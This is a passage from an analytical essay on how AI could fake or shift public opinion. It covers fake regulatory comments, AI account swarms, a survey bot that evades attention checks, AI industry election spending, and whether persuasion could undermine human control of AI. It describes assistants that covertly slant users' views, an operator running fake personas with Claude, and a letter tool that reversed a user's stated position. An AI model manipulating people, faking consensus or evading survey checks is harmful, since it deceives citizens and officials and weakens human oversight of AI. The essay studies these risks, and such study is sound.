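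Most of those chatbots had not been instructed to persuade anyone. The same researchers found in experiments that talking to a chatbot improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did, so ordinary use may inform voters more than it misleads them. But a chatbot can influence people without being instructed to. In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024), 935 American voters discussed the presidential candidates with three language models that had not been told to take sides. The Democratic candidate's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

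AI can also influence people's views outside political conversations, such as when it helps them write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with the help of a writing assistant that secretly favoured one answer. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and what they said they believed in a survey afterwards.

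This reply largely answers Simon's point about reach, because a company with a popular assistant already has the attention that a campaign would have to buy. It is less convincing on competition, since people who consult a chatbot also hear from friends, journalists and parties. People would probably notice a heavy slant, because anyone can put the same question to a public chatbot and publish the answer, but a slight slant on an obscure ballot measure would be much harder to detect. In a vote on how to regulate AI, the companies that run the chatbots would have a stake in the result.

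## Can the appearance of public opinion be faked?

Officials often don't know what their constituents want, and some change their votes when they find out. The political scientists Butler and Nickerson surveyed New Mexicans about a state spending plan and sent a random half of the legislators the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that those legislators became much more likely to vote as their districts wanted. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Cole found that phone calls from constituents made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill.

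Few campaigns move voters that far. The survey answers and the calls were genuine, but a busy legislator cannot easily check that. A company that can fake such signals may get the decision it wants without changing any citizen's mind. Making a paid or automated campaign look like spontaneous public opinion is called astroturfing.

### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal "net neutrality", the rules that stopped American broadband providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging them for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million. In May 2021 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

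Fake comments came from both sides. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million comments for repeal. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), a single student produced 7.7 million against it, and another 1.6 million came from an unknown source. The student made up names, while the industry's campaign used those of real people, including a New Yorker who had died seven years earlier.

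Law & Crime, quoting James's report, traces the industry's money to Broadband for America, a non-profit that put $4.2 million into the campaign, about 50 cents for each fake comment. Common Dreams (2021) lists AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast among the non-profit's members. The organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

The organisers hired marketing companies called lead generators, which collect people's details by offering rewards such as gift cards or cheap children's films. The plan was to ask people who accepted an offer whether they also wanted to join the campaign, and to create a comment for each person who agreed. Nearly every lead generator made up the answers instead of asking. Arbel (2021) reports that contractors copied names from existing lists, including one from a data breach, and that the organisers ignored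 warning signs.

James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm directly knew of the fraud, so it did not find that they had broken New York law. Three lead generators agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million in 2021, and three more agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *3 Companies Fined for Millions of Fake Comments to FCC*, 2023). The first three had also worked on more than 100 other campaigns, helping to generate over a million comments to federal agencies and 3.5 million signatures on letters and petitions.

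The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017, but the fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. Pai had voted against the rules in 2015 and proposed the repeal himself, and the commissioners split 3 to 2 along party lines. American agencies must respond to the substantial arguments in public comments, but they don't have to follow the majority. The repeal also went against most of the genuine comments. Ryan Singel of Stanford University reported in *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) that 99.7% of the roughly 800,000 comments that were not copies of a standard text opposed repeal. People who write to a regulator are not a cross-section of the public, but the FCC could have worked out what the genuine commenters thought if it had wanted to follow their views.

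This sorting was possible because the fakers reused their text. Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38% of the total, according to EIN Presswire's *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In the same month as James's report, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that AI would soon let campaigners write convincing comments in bulk without the telltale repetition.

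### Clean-air rules in California

In June 2025 the air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put a fee on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The regulator had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while a typical proposal attracts fewer than ten comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) revealed that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a consultant whose lobbying firm's clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, had hired CiviClick.

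Whether AI wrote the emails is in dispute. After the story appeared, CiviClick's chief executive told the newspaper that AI had not written them, although the company was using the tool in other campaigns. He would not explain how the company had generated the emails, citing confidentiality agreements.

The number of fake emails is also unknown. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied. Two had sent an email, and three knew nothing about one. Even if those five were a random sample, their answers would be consistent with anywhere from about 15% to 95% of the emails being fake. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who learn that their name was used have more reason to reply. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had drafted.

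Two changed votes would have passed the rules, so the emails could have been decisive. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", a claim Klink had an interest in making. The board was under other pressure too. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a longer version of the story in Government Technology, mentions a federal prosecutor who threatened to challenge the rules in court and a meeting at which many residents objected to the cost. Nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to Klink. Nobody has shown how the board would have voted without the emails.

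Even if every email had been genuine, their 20,000 senders would have been about one in 850 of the region's residents. The emails could show that some people felt strongly, but not what most people wanted.

Similar complaints have come from the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people told reporters that they had never sent the emails against local air-quality rules that carried their names. According to Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026), the group behind that campaign claimed victory when the regulator's staff recommended a delay. The order of events fits that claim but does not prove it. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named in them had not sent any. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the air-quality rules, reports in *California lawmakers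 urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 Californian officials asked for a formal investigation of the two Californian campaigns in March 2026.

### Comments on a data centre

One disputed consultation concerns Project Jupiter, a data centre in southern New Mexico that Oracle and OpenAI plan to use. Its gas-fuelled power plant needs a state air-quality permit. KSFR's *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission* (2026) reports that letters of support appeared in the names of residents approached by the project's canvassers, and that these residents said they had not agreed to the letters.

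The state's Attorney General, Raúl Torrez, then examined all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, describes irregular patterns on both sides:

- More than 10,000 comments repeated the same letter in favour of the project. They came from about 9,000 internet addresses, and most gave phone numbers from outside the state.
- About 4,700 comments, mostly against the permit, came from only 17 internet addresses.
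- A single computer sent 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organisations. Several of the officials said they had not authorised them.

Torrez concluded that a "substantial share" of the comments did not come from members of the public acting on their own. He added that he had not established who was responsible for any of the comments or what those people intended. The first two patterns may have innocent explanations, since supporters may click a button on a campaign's website, and a local group may collect comments on paper and upload them from its office. An innocent explanation is harder to find for the third. Torrez did not claim that AI wrote any of the comments, and form letters can be written without it.

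The state had not decided on the permit by October 2026, so the comments had not yet affected it. KRWG's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reports that the hearing officer had moved the public hearing to 7 December. KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026) reports that the department had changed its comment website in response to the reports of fraud.

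### Letters to legislators

The best experiment on AI-written letters dates from 2020 and used GPT-3, an early language model. Researchers at Cornell University had students write letters to legislators on six subjects, such as gun control and taxes, and trained GPT-3 on those letters to write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to over 7,100 state legislators. Gothamist's *Politicians can't tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* reports that legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. The reply rates did not differ on three of the six subjects.

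A reply shows that a legislator's office took the sender for a constituent worth answering, but not that the letter influenced a vote. Current models write far better than GPT-3 did, so the small gap between its letters and human-written ones has probably closed.

Legislators with small districts have one defence against faked messages because they know some of the people who write to them. In February 2025, several Idaho legislators received emails urging them to repeal the state's grocery tax. The emails carried the names and addresses of real constituents but came from a political action committee, and many of the supposed senders denied writing them, according to Finney (2025). Members raised the emails in debate, and the House voted overwhelmingly for a larger food tax credit rather than the repeal the emails had requested. Finney does not mention AI.

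A newer method gets a real person's consent but supplies the opinion. In August 2026, a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians about Paramount's planned takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. Its website offered to help people write to the state's attorney general, who was suing to block the deal. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, a documentary researcher describes typing a sentence thanking him for opposing it. The software returned a letter in her name that urged him to drop the case and included a memory of hardship she had never described.

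She could have edited the letter or declined to send it, and her test alone does not show how the tool treated other people. The vendor's founder says the tool helps people tell their own stories. But if someone skims the draft and sends it, any check would confirm that the sender exists and agreed, and the official would still be wrong about what the sender thinks.

### Networks of AI accounts

The forgeries discussed so far were aimed at officials, but they can also be aimed at the public. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty-two researchers and published in *Science*, describes this danger. It defines a "swarm" as a set of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal in varied words, adjust to how people respond, need little human supervision and operate across several platforms.

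Older networks of automated accounts were easy to spot because they repeated the same message at the same times. A swarm could join many separate communities, talk like the members of each, and introduce the same idea in all of them. Its accounts could then endorse one another's posts. A user who saw conservative, liberal and gardening communities all reach the same view would take it for a broad consensus.

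Faking public opinion would exploit people's sensible habit of trusting a view more when several others hold it. Suppose a reader has no idea whether a chemical is dangerous, and believes that any stranger's opinion has a 60% chance of being right. If five strangers independently call it dangerous, the odds that they are right are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, and she should be 88% confident. If one operator runs all five accounts, she has heard only one opinion and should be at most 60% confident.

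Parts of this account are well documented. Language models can write credible propaganda cheaply, and fabricated images and recordings circulated in several elections in 2024. Pro-Russian networks have published many duplicate articles on sites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers will collect the text and train their models on it. AI accounts can also pass unnoticed in conversation. In 2025 the moderators of a Reddit debate forum disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts there for months, posting more than 1,700 comments.

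Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions of harm to democracy "conditional claims" that may come true, depending partly on how platforms respond. They do not test whether an AI swarm can change a population's opinions. They suggest that the Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016 achieved little partly because human operators were slow and expensive, and that AI would change this. But those accounts also did not reach many people who were open to persuasion, and adding more accounts would not necessarily fix that.

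The proposed defences also have drawbacks. Platforms can look for accounts that act together more than chance would explain, but real protest movements also appear suddenly and repeat themselves. An overly strict detector would silence them, and anyone could dismiss genuine opponents as bots. Schroeder and colleagues therefore aim to make manipulation expensive and risky rather than impossible, for example by acting against the companies that sell fake engagement.

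### Do people follow a perceived majority?

The theory depends on people moving towards what they think others believe. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested a minor form of this effect on a news site where readers vote comments up or down (*Social Influence Bias*, 2013). They gave some of 101,281 comments a single fake vote as soon as each was posted. A fake upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, while other readers cancelled out the fake downvotes. However, upvoting a comment is very different from changing a political opinion.

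Beliefs about what most people think can also affect more serious decisions. Most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately accepted that women should be able to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) told a random half of their participants how many actually did. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the others.

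These men already held the view and only had to learn that it was safe to act on it. People's own opinions seem harder to change this way. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) found that after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2015, Americans came to think that more of their compatriots supported it, but their own attitudes did not change. A fake majority is therefore more likely to keep opponents quiet than to convert them. That may be enough for a company that wants to prevent a restriction, because officials hear only from people who speak up.

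### Operations that AI companies have disclosed

Most of the covert campaigns that AI companies have caught using their models reached few people. *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), by OpenAI, describes five campaigns based in Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and rates none above 2 on a six-point scale of impact. *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes the case closest to a swarm. A commercial operator used Claude to run more than 100 false personas for several political clients, and to decide when each persona should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

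These disclosures are a biased sample because a company can see only what people do with its own systems, and misses an operator who downloads a model and runs it privately. Reach is also a poor measure of success for some campaigns. Although a post with 300 readers is a failure in a national election, 300 letters could be most of what a county commissioner hears about a pipeline.

### Fake answers in opinion polls

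A properly conducted poll should expose a fake majority because the pollster chooses whom to ask, but many online polls rely on people who sign up to answer surveys for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built a program that uses a language model to fill in surveys while posing as a person of a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, questions pollsters use to catch careless or automated respondents.

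Westwood also calculated that in seven national polls taken shortly before the 2024 presidential election, between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed which candidate was ahead. Lopsided opinion is harder to disguise. If 1,000 people divide 600 to 400 against a technology, a campaign would need to add 200 fake supporters to produce a tie. The experiment shows what such a program can do, but it didn't measure how many are already answering polls. Most of those are probably run to collect the payments, and their answers would also distort the results, though not necessarily in any political direction.

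Pollsters had trouble with false answers before language models. In a survey of people who signed up online, 12% of those under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, according to the Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024). Pollsters now check respondents' identities and look for pasted text and answers that arrive too fast. If they rely on such checks alone, they are likely to keep falling behind as models improve.

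Recruiting people by writing to a random sample of home addresses is safer. An invited person could still let an AI answer for her, but a campaign cannot enrol thousands of invented people, because they have no addresses to write to. The method is slower and more expensive, so few pollsters use it for every survey, but they can use it to check cheaper polls. In one online poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same statement to a panel it had recruited by post, 3% agreed.

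## What did money and messages do to American opinion about AI in 2025 and 2026?

The first large campaigns over AI policy came before the American congressional elections of November 2026. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Much of the money went on electing candidates, through advertisements that hardly mentioned AI, so this result does not show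 that the industry tried to change people's minds about AI and failed.

### Two rival networks

The table combines figures from CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) with Bloomberg's post-election figures, which NDTV Profit carried.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known funders | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Greg Brockman, other technology investors | Anthropic; most other donors undisclosed |
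| Main aim | One national set of AI rules in place of differing state laws | Stricter safeguards, and no override of state laws without a comprehensive federal law |
| Funds it said it had raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |

Announced totals can be much larger than the cash in a committee's account. By April 2026 Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised over $140 million, while its latest election filing showed about $51 million in hand. All $25 million it raised in the first quarter came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

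Public First's money is harder to trace because its main organisation is a nonprofit that does not name its donors. Anthropic disclosed a gift of $20 million, which a spokesman told CNBC was for educating the public and not for political purposes. Scripps News attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, which would be twice what the company disclosed.

The two networks disagree less about policy than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some safeguards, particularly for children. They mainly disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI laws, though Public First's leader, former congressman Brad Carson, would accept an override as part of a thorough federal law. The two networks together spent about $117 million, compared with $166 million by the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC in the same elections and $445 million by Elon Musk.

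### Advertisements about other subjects

Both networks' early advertisements mostly avoided AI, according to NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election*. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised two former members of Congress from Illinois for voting for a health insurance law. Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, presenting her as an opponent of immigration raids and President Trump, although people in her district were arguing about a proposed data centre. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement that called its candidate a "MAGA warrior" and came closest to AI when it mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", according to Texas Tribune (2026).

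There were exceptions, such as Public First's February 2026 ads supporting a Tennessee senator's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

The networks avoided the subject because few voters were choosing candidates by it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of surveys from late 2025 and early 2026, ranks AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen faster than any other. An advertisement about immigration can appeal to reasons voters already have for choosing a candidate. If it works, the network gains a grateful member of Congress, but voters have heard no argument about AI. We can therefore learn very little from this spending about how easily a campaign could change people's minds on AI.

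### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's State Assembly, led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. Leading the Future opposed his original bill but accepted a weaker version, which became law. When Bores ran for Congress in a wealthy, heavily Democratic part of Manhattan, the group made him its main target.

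Bores had worked for Palantir, a data analysis company, and says he left over its work for the federal immigration agency. Think Big's advertisements attacked him for that work, even though one of Palantir's founders had donated to Leading the Future. Public First's Democratic arm replied that right-wing billionaires were trying to buy the seat. By June, three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores, according to Fortune (2026). One called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests, and another used a robotic voice for the AI super PAC.

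Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, according to Bloomberg, and all the groups on his side spent a total of $19 million, according to Rogelberg. Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). He thinks the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have helped, but so may $15 million of favourable advertising and the support of trade unions. Lasher was the favourite and the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and he had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Kalla and Broockman's evidence suggests that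 campaign contact might decide a close primary, but both sides were spending in this one, and nobody can isolate the effect of the $8 million.

The attack also did little to change who would be voting on AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a pause in building data centres. Before the vote, Carson had told the Associated Press, "We win either way." After winning, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either company.

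### Why win rates measure little

By Bloomberg's count, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won in November, as did 10 of the 17 whom Public First supported. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The rates, 85% and 59%, mainly reflect which candidates each network chose. A group that supported 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had an even chance could expect 42 wins even if it spent nothing.

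Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Its network spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump won by 18 points in 2024.

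Her defeat is weak evidence that AI money backfired, because Republicans were losing across the country. Democrats took Senate seats in five states that Trump had won by at least ten points, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways from Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*. The New Arab's *US midterms 2026* reports that many people saw the result as a verdict on the war with Iran and on fuel prices. Among the candidates Public First supported, the same swing helped Democrats and hurt Republicans.

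A group can win most of the races it enters and still lose the one it spends the most on. Pro-Israel groups had an even better record than Leading the Future, with 169 of the 185 candidates they supported winning, according to a tracker cited by The New Arab. Yet they lost Michigan's Democratic Senate primary after spending nearly $30 million on it, reportedly the most they have spent on one race.

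Primaries are a better place to look for influence, because voters cannot choose by party label and, in safe seats, the winner of the dominant party's primary usually wins the general election. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, including what it spent against Bores, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. By early July, 25 of its 28 candidates had won their primaries and one had lost. But several were already front-runners, including Kevin Hern, whom it supported for the Senate in Oklahoma (Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*).

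Helping a candidate win also doesn't guarantee that candidate's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

### The threat of spending

Money can influence legislators without changing any election. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning that it would target anyone who regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First was promising to support anyone who led on regulation. If a threat makes a legislator quietly drop a bill, the network has no reason to spend money against her, so election filings record only the threats that failed.

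The cryptocurrency industry set the precedent by spending about $200 million on the 2024 elections. Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies with a value tied to an ordinary one. Lawmakers may have acted out of fear, gratitude or agreement, and the order of events is not enough to tell which. It is also unclear why Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. She may have been responding to the AI industry, or she may have wanted a law closer to California's.

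A network that wants to prevent legislation can succeed by frightening only some senators. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, so 41 reluctant senators can stop one.

However, the threat became harder to carry out. The attacks on Bores drew more money to his side than Leading the Future spent. Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees, and the super PAC's only named Democratic donor said he would not give again. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won a state Senate seat after resisting White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill.

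Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress will now fear the voters more than the spending. That is plausible for data centres, which many voters have strong views about, but less so for technical rules on AI developers, because few voters would notice if a legislator weakened one.

### Which opinions changed

In September 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found 44% of Americans in favour of building data centres and 42% against, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best measure of what happened next. The Center surveyed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Since 1,241 people took part both times, any change between the two surveys can't be due to different people answering.

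| | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) |
| Support them | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) |

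Opinion about data centres changed quickly, while opinion about AI hardly changed. Among people who used AI often, 29% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it. But the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 60% and 64%.

In NBC's November exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, a higher figure than Annenberg's (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). The two figures are not strictly comparable, because exit polls leave out non-voters and a quarter of Annenberg's respondents chose neither side. Answers about AI in general depend heavily on wording. Blue Rose found that 44% of respondents were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about the future development of AI, but only 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about its long-term impact on society.

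Measures of how much voters care about the issue disagree too. In the exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, yet AI had ranked 29th earlier in the year. A real increase in concern may explain part of the gap. The questions also differ, since a voter can name many major factors but can put only one issue first. Even in November, the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher.

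Opposition to data centres may have lost Republicans some votes. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). But people who had already turned against Trump for other reasons may have adopted Democratic candidates' view of data centres, and researchers cannot determine from a single survey which came first.

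### Why people turned against data centres

Many Americans saw data centres go up near them. The Washington Post's Clara Ence Morse told the PBS journalists Desjardins and Anderson that this was one reason for the change, and that some people's energy bills had soared. Brookings cites a survey in which 77% worried that data centres would raise their electricity rates. But bills may matter less than that figure suggests. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and only 10% utility costs. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers.

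Direct experience also can't explain opposition among people with no data centre nearby. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found majorities against new data centres in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states it examined. Many of these opponents must have formed their views from news, social media or politicians.

At least among Republicans, politicians seem to have followed the change in opinion rather than started it. In Zaller's theory, a president's endorsement should be a strong cue for his own party's voters. Trump championed data centres throughout, yet opposition among Republicans in the Annenberg survey rose from 39% to 54%. According to Morse, Republican candidates' statements became more negative than positive only in August, after the second Annenberg wave. Texas's Republican governor, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development,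 paused data centre construction that month.

The same timing limits how much the counter-campaign can explain. Candidates and their allies broadcast far more advertising against data centres than for them, but most of it probably came after the rise that Annenberg measured, because election advertising is heaviest in the autumn. The advertising may still have hardened opinion and made the issue more salient.

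Bloomberg also cites a series of AI-enabled hacks as a source of concern. Hacks should have made people more worried about AI in general, but measured worry did not rise between March and July. Later incidents could still have contributed to the gloomy answers in November.

### The messages that did aim at opinion

Leading the Future also created Build American AI, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, to argue for the industry's policies. In October 2025 the nonprofit planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, mostly to promote national AI rules over state ones (Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025)).

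The group later boasted of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements asking people to help America "beat China" by giving their contact details. The sign-ups cost only about a dollar each, but filling in a form doesn't show that someone changed their mind. As with other astroturfing, the value of the sign-ups lies in how officials interpret them.

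Build American AI also paid social media personalities. The first posts praised American innovation, and influencers were later offered $5,000 a video to warn that China might take Americans' data and jobs, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*. One early post was labelled as advertising but did not name who had paid for it. OpenAI and Palantir denied funding the group. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Model Republic identifies more than 80 X accounts that it believes took money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, mostly without disclosing it. Model Republic inferred the payments from patterns in the posts, so it could be wrong about individual accounts. Neither WIRED nor Model Republic measured whether the posts persuaded anyone.

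The industry was late to respond to opposition to data centres. Inc. Russia reports that Build American AI announced its multimillion-dollar campaign in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin only after the Annenberg survey had recorded 61% opposition. By then, many people had heard months of arguments against data centres and few in their favour. Most Americans also distrusted the people most likely to defend the industry. In March, 67% told Blue Rose that they did not trust leaders in government and technology who say AI will not cause widespread job losses.

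### Which arguments work?

Competition with China was the industry's favourite argument, but it seems to have done little for candidates. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works with technology companies, said that it "did not resonate at all" where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*), though this is one insider's impression after a bad election. Blue Rose found that 58% of people would prioritise helping displaced workers over outcompeting the rest of the world in AI, while 20% preferred the reverse. Even Trump voters favoured helping workers, by 50% to 24%. But the question described the second option as letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", which would put off many people who want to stay ahead of China.

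Blue Rose also ran experiments on more than 1,000 short political videos between January 2025 and March 2026, testing how much each one increased support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism did better than those on other topics. A sample script tells viewers that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, promises them a guaranteed job, and says that corporations and billionaires will pay for it. The experiments suggest that fear of AI can win votes for a party, but they did not measure support for regulating AI. The firm's script presents the 75% figure with far more certainty than any forecast of job losses can justify, so misleading messages about AI do not come only from the industry's side.

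Without a survey experiment, we can't tell whether the China argument is weak or whether voters heard a stronger one about their own jobs and towns. The experiment could compare how the China argument and a message about jobs or safety each affect support for a specific AI law.

### What one country's experience cannot settle

The United States had no comparable population that missed these campaigns, so it is unclear whether the industry's money slowed the growth of opposition to data centres or whether its attacks on people like Bores provoked some of that opposition. The two networks also disagreed, so there was no united industry campaign to test. The main public dispute was over buildings that people could see, so the case provides little evidence about campaigns over invisible risks.

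The campaigns were also short. The tobacco companies spent decades encouraging doubt, while Leading the Future had existed for 15 months by election day. It has said it will spend again in 2028. The share of Americans who say the government has done too little to regulate AI did not fall in 2026, so the industry had not talked them out of wanting rules, though they may still not get any.

Americans were unusually worried about AI to begin with. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. An industry campaign would have less to overcome in countries where people start out more hopeful.

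## Could persuasion defeat plans that rely on people to control AI?

In late September 2026, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say so, and that 64% of the 2,140 people in the survey thought AI was developing too quickly. If public opinion were enough to keep AI under control, these figures would be reassuring. But opinions change, and some writers on AI fear that a company, a government or an AI system could change them deliberately. Their argument has four premises:

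1. Keeping AI under human control depends on people choosing restraint.
2. Persuasion can change what those people choose.
3. Somebody, or some AI system, has both a motive and the means to persuade them.
4. Their choice would change before the harm from AI became plain enough to change it back.

If all four premises are true, a plan that relies on people's choices can fail even though those people would have chosen restraint if well informed. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give all four only a 24% chance. The combined chance would be somewhat higher because the premises are not independent. A more capable AI would probably persuade better and would also give its owner more reason to fight restrictions.

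Some ways of controlling AI do not depend on voters. Engineers might build systems that reliably follow instructions, and a company can decide not to release a system. Mass persuasion mainly threatens laws, pauses and treaties that need voters' support. Other plans depend on the judgement of a few officials, or on people refusing to cooperate with a seizure of power.

### Time with each person

Short messages and single conversations have not changed a settled view across a whole population. Barnes (2021) did not expect them to. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, she argued that natural selection would have left people hard to manipulate in brief encounters with strangers they do not trust. In her view, persuaders lack time with each person. A canvasser gets a few minutes with a voter, but an AI companion or assistant could get years, as a spouse or close friend does, and somebody else would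 control the opinions it expressed.

Barnes described three systems and estimated the chance that each would become technically possible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods:

| System | What it would achieve with about half the people who used it | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | After some months, as much influence on their opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
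| Assistant | More trust than their friends on questions they cannot check themselves | 30% |
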